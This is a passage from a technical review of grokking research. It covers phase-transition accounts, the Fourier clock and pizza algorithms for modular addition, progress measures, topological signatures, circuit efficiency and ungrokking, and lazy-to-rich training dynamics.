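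The analogy also implies that a network without a delay should stay close to equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues held the weight norm at 30, which largely removed the delay, and the training path stayed close to the equilibrium curve. They then built an optimizer that adds more random movement. It reached good test accuracy in about 2,000 steps, as AdamW did, but with almost no gap between training and test accuracy.

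These results count against a first-order transition in this network, but they don't overturn the theory of Rubin and colleagues, as Zhang and colleagues claim they do. The two groups studied different architectures, and Zhang and colleagues varied training loss at a single data fraction rather than varying noise or the amount of data. They also sampled only one prime, so they could not see a barrier that emerges as the system grows. A map of test accuracy might also miss barriers inside individual neurons if the neurons switch one at a time and each switch raises accuracy a little. The absence of a dip doesn't rule out a continuous transition either, because a continuous transition needs no barrier.

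The evidence for slow relaxation is indirect. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), a follow-up to the glass account, notes that the entropy map establishes that generalizing solutions are accessible but does not describe how the network moves towards them. The paper proposes measuring how far the parameters move at each step.

Bi and colleagues argue that their shared crossings and growing fluctuations fit a transition better than a general slowdown. However, slow relaxation combined with a fixed limit on training steps could still produce part of that pattern. An entropy map for several primes, at data fractions on both sides of 0.4, would best separate the accounts. If the transition is first-order, the map should show a dip between memorizing and generalizing states that deepens as *p* grows. If it is continuous, there should be no dip, but equilibrium test accuracy should depend more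 and more steeply on the data fraction as *p* grows. If grokking is only slow relaxation, there should be no dip at any *p*, and the dependence on data fraction should stop getting steeper.

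## What changes inside a network that learns modular addition

Testing fundamentality requires looking inside a network, and researchers have done this most thoroughly for modular addition.

### Order in the embeddings

A transformer first converts each number into its embedding, a list of trainable values that starts out random. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, with 256 values in each embedding, and plotted the embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most. After 1,000 training steps, the network had fitted its training set, but test accuracy was about 10% and the plot showed no pattern. After 20,000 steps, test accuracy was perfect and the plotted embeddings lay on a circle.

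To measure this kind of order, they used a simpler model and ordinary addition, without a modulus. The model adds the embeddings of the two numbers and passes the result to a second network, the decoder, which produces the answer. Suppose the embeddings of 6 and 8 add up to the same vector as those of 5 and 9. The decoder then receives identical inputs for the two pairs, so a model that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 from its training set also gets 5 + 9 right. Four embeddings related in this way form a parallelogram. The representation quality index (RQI) is

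RQI = parallelograms present / parallelograms possible

where a possible parallelogram is any two pairs of numbers with the same sum. The index is almost always 0 for random embeddings, and it is 1 when the numbers lie at equal steps along a straight line. In one example, a model with an RQI of 0 had a test accuracy of about 10%, and a model with an RQI of 0.6 had about 90%. Liu and colleagues also calculated the accuracy that a given set of embeddings should allow, and this agreed well with the true accuracy across training sets of different sizes.

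The agreement is partly due to the design of the model. Its decoder receives only the sum of the two embeddings, so it has hardly any way to generalize unless the embeddings are orderly. A transformer's later layers can use the two embeddings separately. The evidence for transformers is a correlation, since the circle and the high test accuracy appear at about the same time. Liu and colleagues also caution that a two-dimensional plot can miss structure, so the patternless plot at step 1,000 doesn't prove that the embeddings had no order.

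Some of the structure needed for generalization was visible even before training, when the initial random embeddings were plotted along the directions that dominated at the end of training. This structure is far from a working method of addition, but it means that the final representation may not be entirely new.

Liu and colleagues also modelled how the order arises. In their simplified theory, training pairs with the same sum push their embeddings towards a parallelogram. With too few training pairs, the embeddings can settle into many arrangements, most of them useless for unseen pairs. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts a threshold at about 40% of the table. Above it, more data make the line form faster. Trained models showed the same threshold and a similar trend in speed. The 40% figure is close to the boundary that Bi and colleagues found for modular addition,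 but the toy problem has only 55 pairs and a different decoder, so the match may be a coincidence.

### The algorithm in a trained transformer

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) traced the calculation from the embeddings to the final scores. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with weight decay and no layer normalization. It soon fitted its training pairs but generalized only after about 10,000 epochs.

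The trained network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds by rotating. The number *a* has the angle *wa*, where

w = 2πk / p

and the frequency *k* is the number of times the numbers go around the circle as one counts from 0 to *p*. The calculation has three steps.

1. The embedding gives the position of each number on the circle: cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for the first, cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*) for the second.
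2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values into the position of the sum, using two identities from trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output layer scores every candidate answer *c* by comparing its position with that of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score in step 3 is highest when *c* is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The network needs no separate step for the modulus, because a sum that passes *p* wraps around the circle. The products in step 2 are the non-linear features that a linear model lacks.

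### Working out 2 + 4 modulo 5

With *p* = 5 and *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart. The number 2 is at 144 degrees, where the cosine is −0.81 and the sine is 0.59. The number 4 is at 288 degrees, where the cosine is 0.31 and the sine is −0.95. Step 2 gives

cosine of the sum = (−0.81)(0.31) − (0.59)(−0.95) = 0.31

sine of the sum = (0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.95

These are the cosine and sine of 72 degrees, which is the position of the right answer, 1. Step 3 gives the scores in the first row of this table. The second row repeats the calculation with *k* = 2, where neighbouring numbers are 144 degrees apart.

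| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With either frequency alone, the right answer scores highest, but by only 0.69. With both, it leads by 2.5, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other.

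Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. With a modulus of 113 and one frequency, the best wrong answers score 0.998 and the right one scores 1, so a little noise could put a wrong answer first. The network of Nanda and colleagues relied on the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

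### Describing the network and intervening in it

Some of the evidence for this algorithm is descriptive. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had substantial strength in the embeddings. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, a formula made of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85% of each neuron's variation. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

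A description can fit a network well and still include something the network doesn't use. For example, one of the six frequencies in the embeddings played no significant part in the later layers. Nanda and colleagues therefore also altered the trained network and measured the loss after each change. Some of these tests involved ten directions in the MLP layer's activations, a cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency.

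| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of 4.73. With only those directions, it did slightly better than the intact network. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss substantially, but removing any other frequency did not raise it.

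These tests show that the trained network's performance on this task depends causally on the key frequencies and on almost nothing else. They don't show that the appearance of these frequencies caused the late rise in test accuracy, because the tests cover only the network at the end of training.

### Restricted and excluded loss

To study the earlier stages, Nanda and colleagues used progress measures, continuous quantities that change before a visible jump and track what leads to it. They took the network's state at many points in training and removed parts of its output. For each candidate answer, the network's scores for all input pairs form a 113 × 113 table. They used the Fourier transform to rewrite each table as a sum of waves, which can be kept or deleted individually.

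Restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the waves that encode *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies are kept. It is low if the Fourier algorithm alone can produce the right answers.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those key frequencies are removed. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should hardly affect them. A low excluded loss therefore suggests that the network has memorized its training pairs, while a high one means it needs the Fourier algorithm even for pairs it has trained on many times.

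The two measures divide training into three periods.

| Period | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Continues to fall | Drops suddenly |

During memorization, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network fits its training pairs without using the key frequencies.

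Training and test loss barely change during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, but the network comes to depend on the Fourier algorithm for training pairs that it already answered correctly. The weights shrink steadily over this period. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay drives the shift, because the Fourier algorithm can fit the data with smaller weights.

Test loss drops only during cleanup, when the weights shrink sharply and the embeddings and output weights concentrate in a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues interpret this as the removal of memorized answers, which had interfered with a circuit that already worked.

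A network can contain a working circuit while its test accuracy is still low. Suppose that, for an unseen pair, the Fourier algorithm scores the right answer 3 points above every other answer, but the remains of memorization add 5 points to one of the wrong answers, so the network gets the pair wrong. With more training, the lead gradually grows to 4 points and the amount added by memorization gradually shrinks to 3.9, so the network gets the pair right. If most unseen pairs switch from wrong to right at about the same time, test accuracy jumps.

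### A different computation that forms gradually

The three periods support the claim that the change is fundamental. By epoch 1,400, the network fits its training set without the key frequencies, but by epoch 14,000 it needs them. It has replaced answers that apply only to pairs it has seen with a method that works for the whole table. This evidence meets the standard for a qualitative change because it comes from removing parts of the network, not from the shape of the test curve.

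The same measurements are evidence against a sudden change of algorithm. The Fourier algorithm develops over thousands of epochs, during a plateau in training and test loss. The network does learn a new algorithm, but the steep part of the test curve doesn't mark when it formed. Nanda and colleagues attribute grokking to the "gradual amplification" of structured mechanisms, followed by the removal of memorization. They report similar results for other network sizes, primes and amounts of training data.

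The case for a change of computation is incomplete because it remains largely unclear how the memorizing solution produces its answers. Nanda and colleagues worked out the final algorithm in detail, but they identified the memorizing solution mainly by what it lacks. It fits the training pairs, but it fails on unseen ones and doesn't need the key frequencies.

Both measures can also be applied to earlier stages only after training ends, when an experimenter can tell which frequencies are important. If the network built up other frequencies and then dropped them, restricted loss would miss that progress. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when a network will grok. The progress is also not perfectly even, since the trend in restricted loss changes when test loss starts to drop.

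A high restricted loss at epoch 1,400 doesn't rule out a faint early version of the circuit, because very weak waves in the scores would hardly lower the loss. Liu and colleagues also found traces of the final structure in untrained embeddings. The measurements show that the network did not rely on the key frequencies when it first fitted its training set. It is harder to determine whether some of the circuit already existed by then, and accounts of replacement and refinement differ on this.

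The two losses are stronger causal evidence than a correlation but weaker than a full experiment. Each is a removal test, so it shows what the network depends on at that moment. But the claim that the growing circuit *produces* the later jump is inferred from the order of events and the final network's dependence on the circuit. A direct test would suppress the key frequencies throughout training and check whether the network still generalizes. The network might learn to use other frequencies instead, so the experimenter would have to suppress those too.

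### The clock and the pizza

Networks can generalize perfectly using algorithms other than the one Nanda and colleagues found. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other gave every input symbol equal attention, so only the layers after attention could perform non-linear operations on the two numbers. Both learned circular embeddings and reached 100% test accuracy.

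The network with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The other network used the pizza, which starts from the same positions on the circle but takes the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line is nearest. The lines divide the circle into slices, hence the name. The clock has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily compute.

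The two algorithms give each candidate answer slightly different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza's score, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, makes some sums harder than others. At frequency 1 modulo 5, the factor is 1 for 3 + 3 but only 0.31 for 2 + 4, although both sums equal 1. A clock would give the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. When two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, so the pizza gives every answer nearly the same score.

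Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the algorithms. Their measure of "distance irrelevance" is close to 0 if the score for the right answer depends only on the difference between the two numbers, and close to 1 if the difference has no effect. It was 0.17 for the pizza network, which has equal attention, and 0.85 for the clock network, which has ordinary attention. They also compared how small changes in the first and second embedding affect the scores. The effects were 99% alike in the pizza network, which adds the two embeddings first, and 33% alike in the clock network.

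With only the strongest circle left in its embeddings, the pizza network answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly. It failed completely at certain differences between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, each at a different frequency, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because each circle works at some differences where the others are weak. The clock network kept 100% accuracy with three circles. For each circle alone, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

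This intervention shows that the network's answers depend on the circles, but it doesn't explain every part of the computation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked what the MLP layer does by listing its outputs for all possible inputs, without working out how its weights produce them.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two designs, networks with weak attention tended to learn the pizza and those with strong attention the clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues use "phase transition" for this difference between trained networks with different settings, not for a change in one network during training. Near the boundary, some networks may use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others.

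Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the paper's strict criterion for circular embeddings, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. These runs covered a wide range of attention strengths, so the figures don't describe standard transformers. But they are a reason to check that a new network uses a few clear frequencies before applying restricted loss to it.

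### Are they really different algorithms?

Two later papers dispute how different the clock and the pizza are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesizes that both approximate the same map, from a pair of angles to the angle of their sum, and differ only in how they divide the computation into intermediate steps.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In a pizza network modulo 59, for instance, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining several frequencies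 leaves one answer.

The disagreement is mostly about the level of description. Clock and pizza networks perform different operations and do worse on different pairs, but at a more abstract level both locate the sum on several circles. A claim that a network has changed its algorithm should therefore specify the level. A network that moved from the pizza to the clock during training would change its algorithm at the lower level but not at the higher one. Moving from memorization to either algorithm is a larger change, because a store of separate answers differs from both at both levels.

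### Measuring loops in the representation

A circle in a two-dimensional plot might be a product of the projection, so persistent homology measures loops in the full space. The method treats each embedding as a point and joins all points that are closer than a chosen distance. As this distance grows, points arranged in a ring join into a loop, and at some larger distance the connections across the middle fill it in. The loop's persistence is the difference between the two distances. For 113 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the loop forms at a distance of 0.06 and fills in at about 1.74, so its persistence is about 1.7. The small loops that arise by chance in a random cloud of points usually fill in soon after they form.

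*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) applied this to a network's activations during modular addition. The persistence of the longest-lasting loop was negligible before grokking, then rose sharply at the transition and stayed high. The paper calls this mathematical proof that the loop exists. Even if it is, the result describes the shape of the activations and doesn't establish that the network uses the loop to add.

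Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, carried out a more extensive study. They trained two-layer transformers and MLP networks on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197, with 20 to 30% of the table as training data and five seeds per setting. They centred and normalized the points before measuring loops. For *p* = 197, the approximate values were:

| Measurement | Before generalization | After generalization |
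|---|---|---|
| Longest-lasting loop, transformer embeddings | 0.08 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| All loops added together, transformer embeddings | 20 | 30 to 50 |
| Longest-lasting loop, MLP network embeddings | 0.08 | 0.29 to 0.35 |
| All loops added together, MLP network embeddings | 20 | 30 to 70 |
| Local dimension of transformer activations | 20 to 25 | 5 |

The last row estimates how many directions a point's nearest neighbours spread out in. Its fall means the activations have settled onto a much simpler shape. In the transformers, the persistence of the main loop rose when test accuracy rose. This happened around steps 15,000 to 20,000 when they were trained on 30% of the addition table, and around steps 35,000 to 45,000 when they were trained on 20%.

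To test whether long training alone creates the loop, Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10% of the labels shuffled, the transformers still generalized, and the persistence of the main loop in the embeddings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 with test accuracy. With 20% or more shuffled, the networks did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and the correlation largely disappeared. This control links the loop to generalization but doesn't show whether one causes the other, because wrong labels could prevent both. Tang and colleagues call persistent homology descriptive, not mechanistic.

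The timing is evidence against the loop as the cause of the jump. In the transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before persistence did, while in the MLP networks the two changed at roughly the same time. The lag in the transformers is only two of the 500-step intervals at which Tang and colleagues saved the networks, but it was consistent across runs. Persistence is not a progress measure in these transformers, because it doesn't change before the jump.

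This need not conflict with the finding that the Fourier circuit forms before test accuracy rises, because the two methods measure different things. Restricted loss isolates a few frequencies, while persistence depends on the distances between whole embeddings, including whatever memorization has left in them. The loop may become clear only as cleanup removes those remnants. The choice of metric also matters. In one run, Tang and colleagues kept or removed the dominant frequencies and measured accuracy instead of loss, and the results closely followed test accuracy. Accuracy has the same threshold in all these measurements, so it could hide the gradual progress that Nanda and colleagues saw in the loss.

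Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, report a change in the opposite direction. They trained twelve two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 and 113. For each, they added up the persistence of all loops among 300 test activations, then compared the totals before generalization (test accuracy below 50%) with those after it (at least 90%). Training accuracy was at least 99% at every point compared. Total persistence fell in ten runs, by between 7.4 and 90.1, and rose in two, by 3.7 and 4.5. The average change over the twelve runs was −35.2.

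The results differ in direction but need not contradict each other. Tang and colleagues' clearest results concern embeddings, while Sun and colleagues measured activations near the output, where one strong loop may replace several weak ones. Tang and colleagues saw this in the third hidden layer of their MLP networks for *p* = 149, where the longest-lasting loop grew while the total fell from about 15 to between 8 and 10.

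Sun and colleagues also used raw distances, so halving every activation would halve the total persistence without changing the shape. Since weights shrink during grokking, some of the fall could be a change of scale. They say they have not shown that the pattern holds after normalization, and they make no causal claim. Settling the matter would require computing the longest loop and the total persistence on the same networks, at every layer, with and without normalization.

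## Replacement or refinement: rival accounts of what changes

Training can only adjust a network's existing parameters, so refinement and replacement differ in what those parameters do. Training refines a computation if it only changes the strengths of the parts that were already producing the answers. It replaces a computation if the correct answers come to depend on parts that were not producing the answers when the network first fitted its training set.

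One test for replacement is whether the network's features change during the delay. Linear models fail this test because they only reweight fixed inputs. But features can change without the algorithm changing, for instance if a network comes to store the same circle of numbers along different internal directions.

A second test, which Nanda and colleagues apply with their excluded loss, is to remove the part that seems new and see whether the old behaviour returns. By this measure, it returns early in the delay but not at the end, when the network no longer has memorized answers to fall back on.

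The third test is whether one continuous description can explain both memorization and generalization by changes in the strengths of a fixed set of components. If the components themselves must also change, the process is not refinement. Continuity alone proves little, because the equations of gradient descent describe every run from start to finish, whatever the network learns.

### Two circuits competing for weight

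*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that two circuits can fit the training pairs. A memorizing circuit stores the training answers, while a generalizing circuit gives correct answers for the whole table. Each circuit scores the candidate answers, and the network adds the two sets of scores.

The memorizing and generalizing circuits differ in efficiency, meaning how large a score a circuit produces for a given weight norm. Once a network answers every training pair correctly, it can still lower its loss by scoring the right answers further above the wrong ones, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training therefore favours the more efficient circuit. If that is the generalizing circuit, training gradually shifts weight to it and test accuracy rises. The rise is delayed only if the network learns this circuit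 more slowly than the memorizing one.

Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, each multiplied by an adjustable strength. The memorizing table needed a norm of 2 to produce its scores and the generalizing table a norm of 1, but the generalizing table learned much more slowly at first. Test loss fell late, as in grokking. Test loss never fell when they raised the generalizing table's norm to 4, and it fell without delay when both tables learned equally fast.

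Under the third test, this simulation is pure refinement, because the tables stay the same and only their strengths change. Its answers still switch completely from memorized to general. Whether a real network does the same depends on where its generalizing circuit comes from, and in the simulation that circuit is built in.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory predicts that the outcome of training depends on the size of the training set. Each additional pair takes extra weight to memorize, so the memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows. The generalizing circuit already gets the additional pairs right, so its efficiency stays the same. At some critical dataset size, the two are equally efficient. Training should favour generalization above that size and memorization below it. The strength of weight decay shouldn't change the critical size, because weight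 decay penalizes both circuits' weights in the same way.

To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained some transformers on random answers, which a network can only memorize. They trained others on enough real data that wave-based scores made up over 95% of the output. The norm needed for a given score rose with the size of the training set in the memorizing networks but not in the generalizing ones. Efficiency also varied a lot between seeds, and the best memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

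The most surprising prediction was "ungrokking". Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on the whole addition table modulo 113 until they answered everything correctly, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the removed pairs fell almost to zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Networks often forget old examples when they train on new ones, but this training included no new examples. As the theory predicts, accuracy dropped sharply when the remaining training set was below a certain size, and that size was the same for different strengths of weight decay.

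Near the critical dataset size, the memorizing and generalizing circuits might both contribute to the output, which would produce a late rise to only middling test accuracy. The theory allowed for this "semi-grokking" but did not imply it. At least 6 of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs ended this way. Other runs paused at an intermediate accuracy before rising further. One, with 1,532 pairs, stayed near 55% test accuracy for about 10 million epochs and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a second, more efficient generalizing circuit. If so, a network can replace its computation more than once.

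Ungrokking is hard to explain if grokking only refines a single computation. A network that had only become better at what it was already doing would be unlikely to get worse while training on examples it already answers correctly. But ungrokking is not a removal test, because the smaller training set may lead the network to build a new memorizing circuit instead of uncovering the old one.

The critical size is also less definite than the theory suggests, and Varma and colleagues call it "an oversimplified concept". A network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 training pairs, while networks that had already grokked ended at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Final accuracy therefore depends on the network's history as well as its data.

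### Are the circuits really separate?

In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vikrant Varma said that treating the circuits as independent is "completely unrealistic". Memorizing and generalizing networks share many of the same large weights, far more than expected by chance. He thought that one circuit probably cannibalizes the other, and that a memorizing circuit may turn into a different memorizing circuit as it shrinks. A theory that assumes independence can still predict the result of training, but it is a poor guide to how the network reaches that result.

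Varma also offered an explanation for the slow start of the generalizing circuit. Each answer a network memorizes lowers the loss a little on its own, but the parts of a generalizing circuit are useful only together, so training barely strengthens any of them while all are weak. Something must start the process, and the most plausible idea he had heard was that a random network already contains very weak versions of the final circuit. Consistent with this, Varma and colleagues note that a network's key frequencies are typically those that were strongest in its random starting weights.

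This is the best argument for calling the change refinement, but a strong wave in the starting weights is only part of what the computation needs. To add two numbers, the network must also multiply the waves for both and compare the result with every candidate answer. If training assembles these steps, the network acquires a new computation that uses existing components. If a complete but weak version of all three steps exists at the start, training only amplifies it. Favoured starting frequencies don't show which of these happens.

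The theory also relies on weight decay, although some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is therefore incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself have a similar bias toward efficient circuits.

### Fixed features and the tangent kernel

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) gives an account of grokking that doesn't need weight decay. In this account, a network first fits its training data with almost the same features it started with (lazy training) and only later changes those features (rich training).

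The distinction has an exact form. Let *f*(*w*, *x*) be the network's output for input *x* with parameters *w*, and let *w*₀ be the starting parameters. As long as training stays in the lazy regime,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(*w*₀, *x*) lists how much the output for *x* would change if each parameter increased slightly. While these lists stay fixed, they act as a fixed set of features, and training only chooses how to weight them. The tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are under these features:

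K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′)

If *K* is large, a training step that corrects the output for *x*′ also changes the output for *x* a lot. If *K* is zero, the step leaves the output for *x* unchanged.

A network with many more parameters than training examples can usually fit all the examples with fixed features, but its prediction on a new input then depends on the answers for training inputs that the kernel treats as similar. In modular addition, this can lead to wrong predictions. When a very wide, randomly initialized network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, the kernel depends only on how many symbols two pairs share in the same position. It therefore treats 3 + 4 as similar to 3 + 5 and 2 + 4, but as no more similar to 1 + 6, which has the same sum, than to any other pair without a shared symbol. Two different pairs that share a number in the same position can never have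 the same sum, so the training pairs that the kernel treats as most similar to a new pair have the wrong answer for it.

### Making the delay longer or shorter

For their main experiments, Kumar and colleagues used a task they could analyze mathematically. The input is a list of *D* random numbers, and the correct output is half the square of a weighted sum of them. At the start, the network's kernel favours linear functions over quadratic ones by a factor of *D*/(2ε), where ε is a setting that controls how well the kernel suits the task. With *D* = 100 and ε = 0.1, the factor is 500. The number of training examples needed would grow with *D*² for a network with fixed features, but grows only with *D* for one that learns features. When the number of examples is between these two amounts, a network can generalize only by changing its features.

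The network was trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It began by fitting a linear function to the quadratic answers, which raised the test loss. From around epoch 1,000 to 2,000, its weights began to line up with the direction that determines the answer, and test loss fell. The weight norm rose during this run and also in a small network that grokked addition modulo 23 without weight decay, so a falling norm can't be the general cause of grokking.

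Next they changed how lazy the training was by multiplying the network's output by a number α (unrelated to the α in the weight-norm law). With a large α, tiny changes in the parameters can fit the data, so the features hardly change. They adjusted the learning rate so that training began at the same pace for each α. A larger α lengthened the delay, and a small enough one removed it. Lowering ε also lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss, because a network with unsuitable starting features had to learn better ones.

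In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept α the same and changed the answers the network had to learn. They ranked the patterns of answers that the starting kernel could represent, from easiest to hardest for that kernel, and used one pattern at a time as the task. The network generalized at once on pattern 1, late on pattern 70 and not at all on pattern 100. Generalization therefore came late when the starting features were poor but there was enough data to learn better ones.

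They also varied α in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, and the delay on modular addition grew or vanished accordingly. This is good evidence that the speed of feature learning affects the delay on the standard task. It doesn't show that the transformer's features did not change while test accuracy was flat, because they varied the length of the delay but did not record what happened during it.

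The lazy-to-rich account passes the test of moving features, because the features at the end of training differ from those at the start. This replacement is compatible with a continuous description. In the polynomial task, a single formula gives the test loss at every step from two averages of the weights, both of which change smoothly. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise derives both stages from one training process, which moves quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one.

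Some researchers conclude that the delay is avoidable. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes grokking as "a special case of a poorly initialized setup". Starting with smaller weights or larger target values can put the network in the rich regime from the beginning, so that it learns the same kind of features without the delay.

### Kernels that learn features

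A kernel doesn't have to stay fixed, and a model doesn't need neurons to learn features. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports grokking on modular arithmetic through a matrix called the average gradient outer product:

M = average over the training inputs of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

Here ∇f(*x*) lists how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each *input*, not in each parameter. Large entries in *M* mark the inputs and combinations of inputs that most affect the model's current predictions.

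A kernel method can use *M* to learn in rounds. In each round, it fits the training answers with its current kernel, computes *M* from the result, and uses *M* to redefine which inputs count as similar. The next round uses this new kernel. Because each round can fit the training set exactly, training loss may not show that the kernel is becoming better suited to the task.

Miller and colleagues' Gaussian process learned to ignore useless inputs, which is simpler than learning modular addition, where every input matters and the model has to discover which combinations of numbers belong together. Grokking in a model that has to discover these combinations suggests that the important difference is whether a model's features are fixed or change, rather than whether it is a kernel method or a neural network.

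### A representation that improves before the answers do

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested whether features really stand still before grokking. They divided the network into two parts:

f(x) = W φ(x)

The encoder φ is everything before the last layer and produces the representation. The readout *W* is the last layer, which turns the representation into scores.

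To measure the quality of the representation, they grouped the activations by correct answer and projected them at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower critical dimension means the groups are easier to separate. If feature learning began only at grokking, the critical dimension would stay constant until then and drop afterward.

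Instead, it fell throughout training. Chou and colleagues studied modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, using both transformers and simpler networks. Roughly 20 to 80% of the total fall on training inputs, and 5 to 50% of the fall on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. This contradicts a strict lazy-to-rich account, in which features stay frozen until grokking. It is less of a problem for a moderate version, because training is perfectly lazy only in the limit of infinite α, and 5% of the total fall is close to flat.

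The readout behaved differently. Chou and colleagues measured how well its updates suited the training inputs and the test inputs. The advantage for training inputs was typically largest after the network had fitted its training set but before test accuracy rose, and it shrank as the network generalized. This advantage was much smaller in comparable runs without grokking. The readout had adapted to peculiarities of the training examples before the representation was good enough for the network to generalize.

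A late jump can follow from this even if the representation improves steadily. Suppose that the representation gives the right answer a lead of a certain size on unseen pairs, and that the readout's training-specific weights add random noise to all 113 scores. On the training pairs, the readout has tuned the same weights to give the right answers, so training accuracy can be perfect from the start. Test accuracy depends on the size of the lead relative to the noise (its standard deviation):

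| Lead relative to noise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 1% | 8% | 31% | 66% | 91% | 99% |

The first step in the lead adds only 7 percentage points, while the third adds 35. If the readout also becomes less biased towards the training pairs, the noise shrinks as the lead grows, and the rise is even steeper.

Chou and colleagues used the same division to reject one well-known example, the *Omnigrok* experiment with handwritten digits. They fitted a fresh readout to the representation at each stage of training. During the delay, the fresh readout had a much smaller gap between training and test accuracy than the network itself, so the network's own readout caused part of the gap. But the fresh readout's accuracy was also falling and the critical dimension was rising, which means that early training was damaging the representation. Both trends disappeared,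 as did the delay, when the network had normal starting weights and a full training set. Kumar and colleagues had used this digit task as evidence that the lazy-to-rich account applies beyond arithmetic, and that evidence now looks weaker.

The critical dimension measures how well a representation separates the answers, but not how the network computes that representation. It would fall steadily whether a new circuit were growing or an old one were improving, so a steady fall cannot distinguish replacement from refinement. On modular addition, removing particular frequencies is more informative.

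### Does the network become simpler?

If a network replaces stored answers with a rule, it should have a shorter description. A fifth of the addition table modulo 113 contains about 2,550 answers. Each takes about 6.8 bits, so a list of them needs roughly 17,000 bits, while a program that adds modulo 113 fits on one line. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tried to detect this difference in the weights of trained networks.

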